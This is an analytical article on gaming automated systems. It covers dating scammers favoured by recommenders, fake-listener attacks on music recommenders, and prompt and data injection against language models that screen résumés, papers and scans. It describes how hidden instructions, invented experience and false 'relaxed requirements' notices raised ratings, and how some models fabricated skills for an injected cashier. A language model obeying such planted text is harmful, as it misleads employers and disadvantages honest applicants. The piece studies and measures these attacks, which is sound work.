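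Answering more messages can raise a dating profile's rank considerably. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be interested in two men, so each gets a score of 0.5 for her interest in him. The first man is genuine and answers one message in ten, so his score for interest in her is 0.1. The second is a scammer who answers 95% of messages, because every reply could lead to a payment, so his score is 0.95. If the system combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, the genuine man gets 0.17 and the scammer gets 0.66. A scammer who has made his profile appealing with stolen photographs therefore ranks above equally attractive people who are choosier about replying.

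A higher rank also brings the scammer more messages, and replying to them could raise his rank further. He doesn't need to know how the recommender works, because he raises his rank by doing what he already does to find victims.

Content-based recommendation ignores popularity, so a scammer's replies don't raise his rank, but it still relies on what his profile claims. He could rank highly by inventing the age, education and occupation that many users prefer. The 2012 test used suspicious profiles that already existed, and scammers who knew that a site had switched to content-based recommendation might write different ones. Ignoring replies would also deprive the site of useful information about honest people, since a reply is good evidence that someone is available and interested.

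The study predates the deep-learning recommenders that dating apps now use, so it can't show how often those apps promote scammers. The incentive it identified may still exist in any app that learns from activity and tries to predict mutual interest, as Hinge says its recommender does. An app could reduce the problem by giving more weight to a long exchange than to a quick reply, although romance scammers are also prepared to talk for weeks.

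### How far the simulations are from a live platform

The simulations use small, tidy datasets. Huang and colleagues started with 1,892 Last.fm users and kept 701 after removing users and artists with fewer than ten interactions. Their "unpopular" artists therefore had ten or eleven real listeners, and the experiment did not test whether fake users could promote a new song with none. On the larger MovieLens dataset, Mao and colleagues' lower limit of 0.05% amounts to only three fake users, so it is uncertain whether the same proportion would work on a platform with a hundred million users.

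Attackers in these studies also know a great deal about real users. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to public information such as product reviews on Amazon and followers on Twitter. This defense is less convincing for music and dating, where outsiders generally can't see who played which song or who wrote to whom. Mao and colleagues allow the attacker to use data from a closely related service instead, but acknowledge that data from an unrelated service could be less useful.

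The experiments measure only whether a real user would see the target, not how the user would respond to it. On a live platform, the recommender may stop recommending a promoted song if people skip it, but a brief push from fake accounts could make the song genuinely popular if people like it. Fake accounts that achieve the same hit ratio in a simulation could therefore have very different effects in practice.

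Most of the simulations include no working defence. Mao and colleagues state that their attack doesn't solve the problems of registering accounts or avoiding bot and fraud detection. A platform can check how people create and use accounts as well as what they rate, and the simulations don't show how many fake accounts would survive such checks. They also don't show how much of the engagement on live platforms is false.

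Huang and colleagues tested one detector, which looked for unusual rating patterns in the smaller MovieLens dataset. It caught at least 94% of the fake users made by simpler methods but missed between 23% and 38% of those made by their own method. With 5% fake users, the detector cut the hit ratio for randomly chosen films from 1.51% to 0.67%, and with 1%, the attack had almost no effect after detection. The researchers had trained the detector on examples of the same attack, an advantage that a platform facing a new method would not have. Even so, it wrongly removed about 13% of the real users from the data, so the recommender could no longer learn from their ratings.

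## Experiments on language models that screen applications

Promoting a song with fake listeners takes dozens or even thousands of them, but an applicant can try to change a language model's decision with a single résumé, because the model reads whatever the applicant has written.

### How a document can act as an instruction

An employer's program typically combines the job description, the screening rules and the résumé into one text and asks a language model for a rating or a ranking. Developers train these models to follow written instructions. The program can label the résumé as material to assess, but the label is only more text. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Publish to Perish* that models can't reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from outside material. So if a résumé contains a sentence that reads like an instruction from the employer, the model may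 follow it. A keyword filter can't make this mistake because its rules are code, which a résumé can't change.

Software that extracts text from a document often ignores the text's colour and size, so words that blend into the page still reach the model, though a recruiter who opens the same file may see nothing odd. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) reports that applicants used the same trick against keyword filters by pasting the whole job description into their résumés in invisible text.

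Prompt injection gives the model new instructions, while data injection gives it false evidence. A model given false evidence can follow its original instructions exactly and still get the answer wrong, as X-ray software can when a patient submits a healthy cousin's film. Most laboratory work has concentrated on prompt injection, but *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that over 90% of the hidden additions in real résumés contained only data.

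### Which hidden text raises a rating

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared both approaches. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, matched people to jobs they might apply for, and drew 150 of these pairs for testing. Each model rated a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers then added hidden text and counted how often the rating rose.

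The researchers tried four kinds of text: an instruction to the model, repeated keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job history, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. The table shows the share of candidates whose rating rose, for some of the models tested. "Reasoning" means that the model writes intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
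| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, much reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23% | 14% | 33% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 33% | 23% | 46% | 81% |

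Keywords were usually the weakest method. Invented experience worked better than a direct instruction in ten of the twelve model settings that Mu and colleagues tested, so a model that learned to ignore instructions in résumés would still be vulnerable to invented experience.

The false notice usually worked best, but it was also much longer than the instruction, repeated its claim in several forms, and told the model how to rate the candidate. Some of its advantage may come from these features rather than from the idea of changing the requirements.

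Mu and colleagues measured each change against the model's own earlier rating, which may itself have been wrong, so a higher rating is not necessarily a mistake. Three models gave the same rating on only 21% of 463 unaltered pairs. One accepted 80% of the candidates and another accepted 20%, so an honest applicant's chances could depend heavily on which model the employer had bought.

Three annotators with experience of hiring in software agreed fully on only 20 of 61 pairs, but they unanimously rejected 19 pairs. The models rated the candidate as at least a potential match in 5% of those 19 cases without hidden text, and in an average of 42% with it, across the models and methods. This is the study's best evidence that hidden text can help clearly unsuitable applicants get through, though it rests on very few pairs.

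### Older and newer models

Newer models were not consistently safer. Averaged over the four methods, hidden text raised the rating of 39% of candidates with GPT-4o mini and 91% with the later GPT-5 on minimal reasoning. With GPT-5 mini, the figure fell from 95% on minimal reasoning to 21% when the model reasoned at length. Reasoning helped the other models less. The average fell from 46% to 35% for Qwen3 and barely changed for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model.

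Mu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's safety training may be responsible, because it teaches the model to judge whether its output is harmful, and a generous job rating looks harmless. But their results for GPT-5 mini on minimal reasoning are strangely uniform. Keywords hardly worked on most models, but they worked as well as anything else on this one. The model may have been reacting to almost any added text, and a test with harmless additions would help to check this.

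Wirth found that reasoning can also make the deception more convincing. He gave three invented CVs for a data science job to two versions of Qwen3 30B, one with reasoning and one without. One candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, another had a relevant master's degree, and the third had a business degree and experience as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the candidate with the doctorate, but when the cashier's CV contained a hidden instruction to select him, both wrote letters recommending him.

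The version without reasoning credited the cashier with technical skills that were not on his CV, which a recruiter could check. The reasoning version used a fact instead, arguing that a native German speaker would fit in best at a firm in Mannheim. When Wirth complicated the instruction by telling the models to present weaknesses as strengths, the reasoning version's output revealed the manipulation by stating that it had "reframed" the cashier's basic skills. Wirth reports individual outputs rather than rates, so the experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

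More recent models can fail too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models whose weights are public: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers inserted text at the top, middle or end of invented résumés. The text was an order to make a favourable decision, a claim that somebody in authority had waived a requirement, or a request to accept weaker evidence. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied.

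Roy and colleagues report that models without safeguards complied about 96% of the time. If one of the four models did not often comply, that figure probably describes the more susceptible models rather than the average of all four. They built 210 résumés for another part of the study but don't clearly state how many they used in this one. Simple safeguards, such as a warning that the résumé is only evidence, helped some models much more than others.

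### When several applicants inject at once

These experiments altered one candidate's document at a time, but applicants compete with one another. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The applicant who cheated added one sentence, which either praised the applicant or told the model to rank the applicant first. Neither sentence added a qualification. The researchers ran each test in which only one applicant cheated 100 times, shuffling the résumés each time.

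They used two pools of ten applicants. In one, every applicant had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, five applicants had ten years and five had five years. The table gives the average number of places one applicant gained by adding the sentence.

| Applicant who cheated | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
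| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

In a group of ten equally strong applicants, each would rank 5.5 on average, so cheating can raise an applicant by at most 4.5 places on average. The gain of 4.2 places with DeepSeek means that it ranked the cheating applicant first in most rankings, in response to praise alone. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed an instruction.

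The advantage shrank as more of the ten equal applicants cheated. With DeepSeek, the chance of gaining any places approached zero once about 80% of them had added the sentence. With GPT-4o-mini, the advantage from instructions shrank in the same way.

Crowding accounts for part of this. Suppose *k* of ten equal applicants cheat and the sentence always lifts them above the rest. They then share the top *k* places, which average (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

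5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

Among ten applicants, one cheat gains an average of 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each, and ten gain nothing. Eight cheats would still gain one place each, while the two honest applicants would lose four each. But DeepSeek's success rate was near zero with eight cheats, which suggests that the sentence had also stopped influencing the model, perhaps because it no longer set anyone apart.

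If a model stops responding to injected text once nearly everybody uses it, the remaining honest applicants lose little. If the model keeps responding, the last few honest applicants lose the most, and each has a strong reason to cheat too. Baxi and colleagues did not study how injection affected applicants who added nothing, so their experiment does not show which would happen in a real applicant pool.

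### Whether a weaker candidate passes a stronger one

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection was less effective on average in the mixed pool and that weaker candidates could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. Their figures for DeepSeek suggest that this happened more than occasionally. The last five places average 8, so the less experienced applicants cannot have started lower than that on average. Those who gave DeepSeek an instruction gained 6.5 places, so they finished at 1.5 or better on average. To do that, they must have come first in about half of the rankings or more, ahead of all five applicants with twice the experience.

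"Occasionally" better describes DeepSeek's response to praise, since a less experienced applicant rose in only 41% of those rankings. When given an instruction, GPT-4o-mini moved such an applicant up in 46% of rankings. The average rise in those cases was at least 5.8 places. Only four rivals had equally little experience, so many of these rises must have put the applicant above stronger candidates.

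However, all ten applicants met the job's stated minimum, so the experiment shows that a less experienced applicant can take a more experienced one's place, but not that an unqualified applicant can. The evidence for unqualified applicants comes from Wirth's cashier and the 19 pairs that Mu and colleagues' annotators rejected. Years of experience are also a crude measure of quality. Baxi and colleagues chose this measure because they could vary it without changing anything else in the résumé.

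### Changing a decision without changing the facts

The sentence of praise worked on DeepSeek even though it contained neither an order nor a false qualification. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) examined this kind of influence more closely, using general reading tests rather than résumés. It mainly tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns only a probability, a choice or a score. In earlier research, hidden orders had steered just 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's chosen answer.

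The researchers added comments to each text and clearly labelled them as coming from outside. A comment could reinterpret a fact already in the text, add a step of reasoning, suggest another way to interpret the question's standard, or argue that a wrong answer had better support. It could not add a fact, give an order or claim authority. For example, two comments presenting the sarcasm in a film review as praise raised Jev's rating from clearly negative to neutral.

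These restrictions make it possible to call a changed decision wrong without debating the new answer. If *R* is the rule that the question sets and *F* is the facts of the case, the correct decision is

*D*\* = *R*(*F*).

A comment that changes neither *R* nor *F* leaves *D*\* unchanged. If the model's decision was right before the comment and changes afterwards, the new decision must be wrong.

One language model wrote the comments, and another rejected any that broke the restrictions. The attacking program tested comments on Jev, measured how they changed Jev's probabilities, and built on the most effective ones. It could add up to ten comments to a text. The table shows how many of Jev's correct decisions the program overturned.

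| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Decisions overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91 | 20 (22%) |
| Judgements about a long story | 67 | 44 (66%) |
| Ratings of film reviews | 58 | 11 (19%) |
| All | 216 | 75 (35%) |

Simply asking Jev again changed only 1.4% of its decisions, so the changes were not random fluctuations. A separate model checked the 75 successful comments and found no violation in 65 of them. Counting only those 65 would put the success rate at 30%. Two people examined 30 of the successes, and in no case did both find that the comment had added a fact.

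Five other models were more vulnerable than Jev, with 47% to 67% of the tested decisions overturned. Three of them were different sizes of the same design. The rate fell from 62% for the smallest to 48% for the middle one, but was about the same for the largest, at 47%.

Wang, Chi and Jiang found that comments reinterpreting the question's standard were the most effective. Such comments arguably change *R*, but in a smaller test the attack still overturned 15 decisions without them, compared with 20 when it could use them.

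Judging a candidate is probably more like the story task than the yes-or-no questions, because job advertisements rarely specify exactly what counts as "strong communication skills". That would make this attack well suited to hiring. But the attacker in the experiment knew the correct answer, saw the model's probabilities and could try repeatedly, needing about 14 attempts for each success. An applicant normally lacks these advantages and gets only one attempt, though practising on a similar model might help.

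The comments that worked in this experiment argued from existing facts, just as a persuasive cover letter does, and employers expect applicants to write one. Unlike honest self-presentation, these comments moved the decision away from the correct one.

### Peer review, products and cancer images

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. Collu and colleagues first tested a hidden request for praise, like those some authors had put in real papers. They took two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each one five times with the request and five times without it. With the request, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. The test is too small to rule out an effect, and the ratings were already so high without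 the request that they had little room to rise.

The researchers then wrote stronger hidden text and added it to 26 rejected papers. They report that it generally worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on tailoring the text to the model, though combining several versions worked when the author didn't know which model the reviewer would use. Some of the text was defensive. For example, it could make the chatbot refuse to write a review or leave a trace that would expose the reviewer's use of it.

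Sellers are in a similar position when a shopping assistant ranks products, because the model compares descriptions that the sellers write themselves. They may find injection easier than job applicants do, since a seller can change a description, check the product's new rank and try again. If many sellers did this, the crowding that Baxi and colleagues observed could reduce each seller's gain.

Language models that accept images can also read text in a scan, so words too faint for a doctor to notice may act as an instruction. Clusmann and colleagues investigated this threat in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Unlike someone making an adversarial example, an attacker who can write on the image doesn't have to calculate any pixel changes. The older chest X-ray classifiers can't follow written instructions because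 they can't read, but altered pixels can still change their output.

### From a model's answer to a hiring decision

None of these résumé experiments tested a complete hiring system. Such a system may first break a résumé into fields for education, employers and skills, and pass only those fields to the model. This step could remove a hidden instruction, which fits none of the fields. It could also make data injection more effective by copying invented skills into the skills field, where they would look like any other skills. Baxi and colleagues gave the models raw text, and Roy and colleagues explicitly left document processing and recruiters' behaviour out of their study.

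A recruiter who reads the shortlisted résumés might notice that the cashier has no relevant experience. Roy and colleagues' results suggest that the model's explanation could also provide a clue. They compared 2,191 decisions before and after an applicant or an unauthorised employee tried to change them. In all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the explanation contained a new fault, such as listing a missing qualification as present. But a recruiter has to check the explanation against the résumé to find the fault. Roy and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that a model's biased recommendations influence the people who review them. Reviewing the shortlist also doesn't help good applicants whose résumés the system ranked too low for anyone to open.

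Newer recruiting agents can take actions as well as rank applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that hidden text could lead an agent to contact someone without permission, alter an applicant's record or store malicious content in its memory. The review calls for tests that follow an attack through the whole system and include how well the system recovers from a partly completed action. It also cautions that benchmark results, even those that include real résumé-screening cases, do not measure how often attacks occur in working recruitment systems.

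## Measurements of gaming on live platforms

Experiments show that hidden text or invented users can change a decision, but not how often people try it. To measure the prevalence of gaming, someone has to search a system in use, and the search will miss some manipulated instances and flag some honest ones. If a detector flags *F* of *N* instances, the prevalence is

(*F* × *P*) / (*R* × *N*).

*P* is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and *R* is its recall, the share of manipulated instances that it flags. Suppose a dating site flags 100 of its 10,000 profiles. If 80 of those flags are right and the detector catches half of the fakes, the site has 160 fakes, or 1.6% of its profiles. The site can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged profiles. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on fakes that nobody has found.

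### Hidden text in real résumés

The best measurement of gaming in hiring is *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, published in May 2026. University researchers worked with hireEZ, a recruitment software company, to search 196,682 real résumés for text that software could read but a person could not see. Some of the résumés came from hireEZ's own system for matching applicants to jobs, and the rest from the applicant-tracking systems where employers store applications.

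| Source | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Flagged résumés with hidden data but no instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching system | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 (1.19%) | 90.5% |
| Applicant-tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 95.7% |

The researchers flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total. Most of the hidden text was data injection, usually a list of skills. Other applicants hid descriptions of past jobs, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of the total, contained an instruction to a language model. Around 60% of these instructions combined several techniques, and 28% were simple requests such as "Hire Me".

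Applicants mostly rely on keywords, which were usually the weakest method in Mu and colleagues' laboratory tests. The researchers suggest that skills hidden in a résumé are more likely than an instruction to survive when an employer's system sorts the résumé into fields.

The researchers found no machine-optimised attacks, in which a program adjusts the hidden text until a particular model gives the desired answer. Such attacks may well be rare, because applicants usually can't test an employer's system repeatedly. However, the search used a language model to separate deliberate manipulation from file-conversion errors, and the model could have misclassified some optimised text as an error because such text often looks like nonsense.

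The 1% figure also doesn't measure the share of unqualified applicants who cheat. The researchers checked flagged résumés by hand to see whether the text was really there, whether a reader could see it and whether it looked like an attempt to influence screening, but they didn't check whether the applicant had the skills. The count therefore includes any qualified people who hid true keywords and leaves out everyone who lied only in visible text.

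Differences between groups of applicants were modest. In the matching system, the researchers flagged 1.26% of applicants with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's degree. The rate for people with doctorates was 0.56%, but that was based on only seven flagged résumés. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest. Technology workers submitted the most flagged résumés because they submitted the most résumés overall, and their rate was close to average.

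### How well the two detectors work

The researchers built two detectors that compare the page a person sees with the text a computer extracts. The hybrid detector checks each piece of text for signs of hiding, such as tiny letters or a colour that matches the background. It then uses a language model to classify only the suspicious passages as deliberately hidden or not. The visual detector uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with all the extracted text and find any text missing from the pictures.

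Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching system. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Manipulation confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, the researchers estimated a precision of 86.1% for the hybrid detector and 92.7% for the visual one. Decorative text and fragments of watermarks often misled the hybrid detector. The visual detector sometimes reported that visible text was missing from the page. It also took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, while the hybrid detector took just over a second and cost about a hundredth of a cent. The researchers used the hybrid detector for the full count.

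They describe the resulting 1% as a lower bound, but it includes false alarms. If the hybrid detector's precision was the same across all the résumés, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags were correct, or 0.9% of the résumés. The true prevalence is above 1% only if the detector missed more manipulated résumés than it wrongly flagged.

The hand checks provide little reassurance about how many manipulated résumés the detectors missed. They found no manipulation in 100 résumés that neither detector flagged, but that result is quite possible even if 3% of all such résumés contain some. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 manipulated résumés, compared with roughly 720 that they correctly found together. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out missed cases in so large a group.

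The overlap between the detectors suggests a much smaller number. The hybrid detector flagged 517 (93%) of the 558 manipulated résumés that the visual detector found. If it caught the same share of those that the visual detector missed, only about 13 résumés escaped both. But this calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, and they probably don't. Both look for the same kind of discrepancy and used the same language model, GPT-5, so a trick that defeats one may well defeat the other.

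Three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly in a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught seven of the 100 and PromptGuard caught five, and only about half of their flags were right. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé, so fewer than 1% of its flags were right. The detectors did badly because they look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of skills is worded just like a visible one.

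This test can't show how much better the new detectors are. The researchers took the 100 manipulated résumés from those both new detectors had already flagged, so neither could have missed any.

### Whether hidden text is becoming more common

The latest rates are falling, although the study's abstract reports that prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the applicant-tracking data, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching system, the flagged share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

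The fall in the applicant-tracking data is probably not due to chance. If the résumés were spread evenly over the period, each half-year had about 8,700, so the number flagged fell from about 105 to 58.

The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching system still kept growing, because hireEZ received more résumés. The rate fell by a third, so the volume of résumés must have grown by more than half for the monthly number to rise. Employers therefore have more hidden text to deal with, although each applicant is less likely to use it than in 2024.

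The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned of the trick, but they tested neither explanation. The first explanation fits the data poorly, because more than 95% of the flagged résumés in the longer series contained no instruction to a model. In 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, applicants were already hiding keywords to influence older software that searched for them. The recent fall could also mean that some applicants now hide text in ways the detector misses.

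The researchers could not tell whether the hidden text helped the people who used it. The résumés came without records of hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on live systems because that could have harmed real applicants.

HireEZ supplied the data and employs at least one of the authors. It also uses both detectors in its products, so it benefits if employers believe that hidden text is common and that software can catch it. The researchers have released their code, so others can repeat the method on different résumés. They can't release the original résumés for privacy and contractual reasons, so outsiders can't check the count.

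### Half a million scam accounts

Huang, Stringhini and Yong (2015), in *Quit Playing Games With My Heart*, studied 510,503 scam accounts that a Chinese dating site had caught over 11 months in 2012 and 2013. The paper doesn't name the site, but *Understanding Online Dating Scams* (2015), a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the research, identifies it as Jiayuan, then the largest dating site in China. It had more than 10 million users and let people create profiles for free.

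Four automatic systems flagged suspicious accounts by checking behaviour, shared internet addresses, repeated photographs and typical scam wording. They raised too many false alarms for the site to block accounts automatically, so trained staff reviewed the flagged accounts and decided which belonged to scammers. The researchers then sorted the confirmed accounts into four types.

| Type of account | Number | Share |
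| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements for escort services | 374,051 | 73% |
| Dates arranged to run up a bill at a particular restaurant or café | 57,218 | 11% |
| Swindlers who build a relationship and then ask for money | 43,318 | 8% |
| Agents for matchmaking services | 35,916 | 7% |

Only about one in 12 accounts belonged to someone most people would call a romance fraudster. The rest were closer to spam or, in the case of the restaurant dates, a different kind of fraud. Reporting half a million "scam accounts" would therefore mislead readers about their risk of losing their savings.

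The true proportions may also differ, because some types are easier to catch. The escort advertisers often used automated programs and sent similar messages to many people. Swindlers wrote personal messages over long periods and often moved the conversation to another service, where the site couldn't see it, before asking for money. A man who paid an inflated restaurant bill might never realise that his date had been part of a scam.

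The 510,503 accounts were caught over 11 months, while the figure of 10 million users describes the site's overall size, so the two numbers don't show that 5% of users were scammers. Scammers also came back after the site blocked them, so one persistent group could account for many of the blocked accounts. According to the site's staff, a typical scam involved two to five people.

The study also provides some evidence on why a dating recommender might favour scammers. Half of legitimate accounts received at least one opening message, compared with 70% of the swindlers and the accounts used for restaurant dates. One in five swindlers received opening messages from at least 90 people. About half of the accounts of both types sent replies, compared with 14% of legitimate users. A system that rewards popularity and replies would tend to promote such accounts, although the study did not examine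 the site's recommendations.

Swindlers created profiles that differed from the average user's. Half claimed to be at least 46, while half of legitimate users were under 26. About 51% of the swindlers said they were widowed, compared with 1% of legitimate users. The researchers suggest that a bereavement is a believable story and helps win a victim's trust.

### Detecting scam profiles

Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues (2019) used such differences to build a detector in *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud*. They collected profiles from a dating site that screens its members and publishes a list of the scammers it catches. The site listed about 3,500 scam profiles, which the researchers expanded to 5,402 because some scammers gave different details at different times. They compared these with 14,720 ordinary profiles, a random third of the site's total.

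The scammers' claims resembled those on the Chinese site. They tended to describe themselves as widowed, and the men claimed an average age of about 50. Half of the men said they were in the military or worked as engineers. The ethnicity they claimed most often was white, followed by Native American, although very few real users were Native American.

The detector combined three programs. One used details such as age and occupation, another used the written description, and a third used captions that a neural network generated for the photographs. Together, they classified 97% of profiles correctly. Labelling every profile genuine would have been correct for about 73% of the whole collection.

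The detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones where fakes are rare, as would the radiologists who looked for fake X-rays. On a site with 100 scams among 10,000 profiles, if it caught 97% of the scams and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine profiles, it would flag 97 scammers and 297 honest people. The site would still need staff to review the flags, as the Chinese site did.

The published list also doesn't show how many scammers the site missed, because any who got past the screening would be among the "ordinary" profiles, which outnumber the caught scam profiles by roughly 13 to one. The detector would have learned to treat those scammers as genuine. Much of the research on romance fraud has the same problem. Bilz and colleagues found 44 studies up to 2021 that met their criteria, and several of the larger ones relied on profiles of known scammers.

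### What dating companies report

The most detailed recent figures come from a congressional investigation of Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and several other dating services. According to Greig (2026), in *Congressional probe faults Match Group for failing to rein in dating app scams*, almost 1.5 million accounts belonging to scammers or other bad actors matched with a genuine Tinder or Hinge user between January and September 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Senate probe finds major gaps in Tinder's protection against romance scams* adds that these accounts matched with at least one user in the United States, and that nearly 500,000 of them exchanged contact information with another user. Match Group itself supplied the figures, giving the Joint Economic Committee over 670 pages of internal documents, as Infobae's *Casi 1,5 millones de estafadores hicieron match en las app de citas* (2026)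 reports.

According to Greig, the investigators also concluded that Tinder showed the profiles of scammers and other bad actors more readily than those of ordinary users, and that Match Group knew this. This is the clearest sign that a modern dating recommender can favour scammers, as Pizzato and colleagues' experiment suggested in 2012. The finding doesn't establish why. Scammers may reply often, use attractive photographs or spend more time on the app.

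Between May 2024 and December 2025, views of the median scammer's profile on Tinder rose by more than 700%. The committee blames poor detection. According to Infobae, company documents described models that Tinder had not retrained on recent data and whose performance had declined. A Match Group official called the claim that some models had gone years without an update "false and misleading".

The median could also rise because detection improved. Suppose Tinder used to catch 800 of every 1,000 scammers after 10 views each, while the other 200 got 80 views each, so the median was 10. If Tinder then blocked those 800 when they signed up, the median among the remaining scammers would be 80, an increase of 700%, even though total views had fallen from 24,000 to 16,000. The total number of views that scammers received would be better evidence than the median.

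In its first transparency report since Australia introduced a voluntary safety code for dating apps, Match Group said it had removed or suspended 660,000 accounts in a year. More than 610,000 of these were for scams and spam, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Reports 660,000 Suspended Accounts in Past Year*. InDaily Queensland's *Popular dating apps ban thousands for abuse, harassment* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the scam and spam accounts were fake.

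It is unclear whether this total covers accounts worldwide or only in Australia. Global Dating Insights describes removals across the company's portfolio of platforms, whereas the Australian Government says the code requires companies to report how many Australian accounts they terminated. If all 660,000 were Australian, fake accounts would be far more common than if the figure were worldwide. Either way, calculating their prevalence would require knowing the total number of accounts and how many fakes the company missed.

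InDaily Queensland reports that automatic systems caught more than 90% of spam on some of the platforms, but only a few percent of abuse and harassment on several. These figures can only be shares of the cases each company eventually found. If automatic systems catch 90 spam accounts and users report another 10, the rate is 90%, even if 500 more remain on the site.

Match Group's figures for accounts removed (610,000) and accounts that matched with users (1.5 million) both count only accounts that the company identified. The first can make the company look vigilant and the second negligent, but if it had identified fewer scammers, both would have been lower and its users would have been no safer. Both figures also mix fraudsters with other accounts. Greig reports that the investigators objected to Match Group combining scammers with spam. On the Chinese site, combining them would have made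 the number of swindlers look about 12 times as large.

The number of fake accounts also doesn't show how many people are cheating, because one person can register many. US senators Hassan and Blackburn mention in a letter to Match Group that the company had seen thousands of verification selfies with similar backgrounds, which probably came from a single scam compound. In Business Standard's *Focus on safety paramount, says Match Group's Senior V-P Yoel Roth*, the company's head of safety says that a limited number of people do the scamming and that the same faces register repeatedly. A fall in the number of fake accounts could therefore mean that fewer people are trying, or that the same people need fewer accounts.

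Other companies publish less. Social Discovery Group's *Online dating giant SDG investigates fresh claims of scammer accounts* (2026) states that the company, which owns Dating.com and has millions of users, shut down more than 30,000 accounts suspected of fraud in 2025. It released the figure after a press report alleged that some users had spent thousands of dollars interacting with members who were not genuine. A company that earns money from conversations loses revenue when it removes a fake profile, so a low number of removals may mean little fraud or little effort to find it.

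The same press release quotes a finding by SumSub that identity fraud across the dating industry had reached nearly 9%, without specifying what it was 9% of. The rate might be far higher among people attempting verification than among established members. SumSub supplies identity checks to Social Discovery Group, so it benefits when fraud looks common.

Restaurant scams, in which a date disappears after an inflated bill arrives, had become more prominent in India over the past two years, Match Group said in Mint's *Match Group eyes India growth even as dating-app scams raise safety concerns*. The company did not disclose how many scam reports it receives there. Huang, Stringhini and Yong had found the same restaurant scam in China more than a decade earlier and saw no reason it would not work elsewhere.

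A new US law may change how dating companies count fraud. Shiel (2026), in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*, reports that apps must notify users if someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud. A warning can reach a victim only if the app has caught the scammer. The law could give companies a reason to record a ban as spam rather than fraud, because they must warn users after each fraud ban.

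### Counting false plays and altered X-rays

Fake listeners are harder to count than hidden text because a false play looks the same as a real one in the records. A music service can count the plays it rejects, but that number depends on its detector. A service that sells advertising has a reason to report few fakes, because advertisers pay to reach real people, while one under pressure from honest musicians may want to announce how many it has removed.

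Outsiders can estimate recall by adding fakes of their own. Suppose researchers buy 1,000 false plays for a song they uploaded, and a month later the service still counts 400 of them. It has caught the other 600, so its recall is 60%. If the service reports that it rejects 3% of all plays, and none of those were genuine, the true share of false plays would be 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%.

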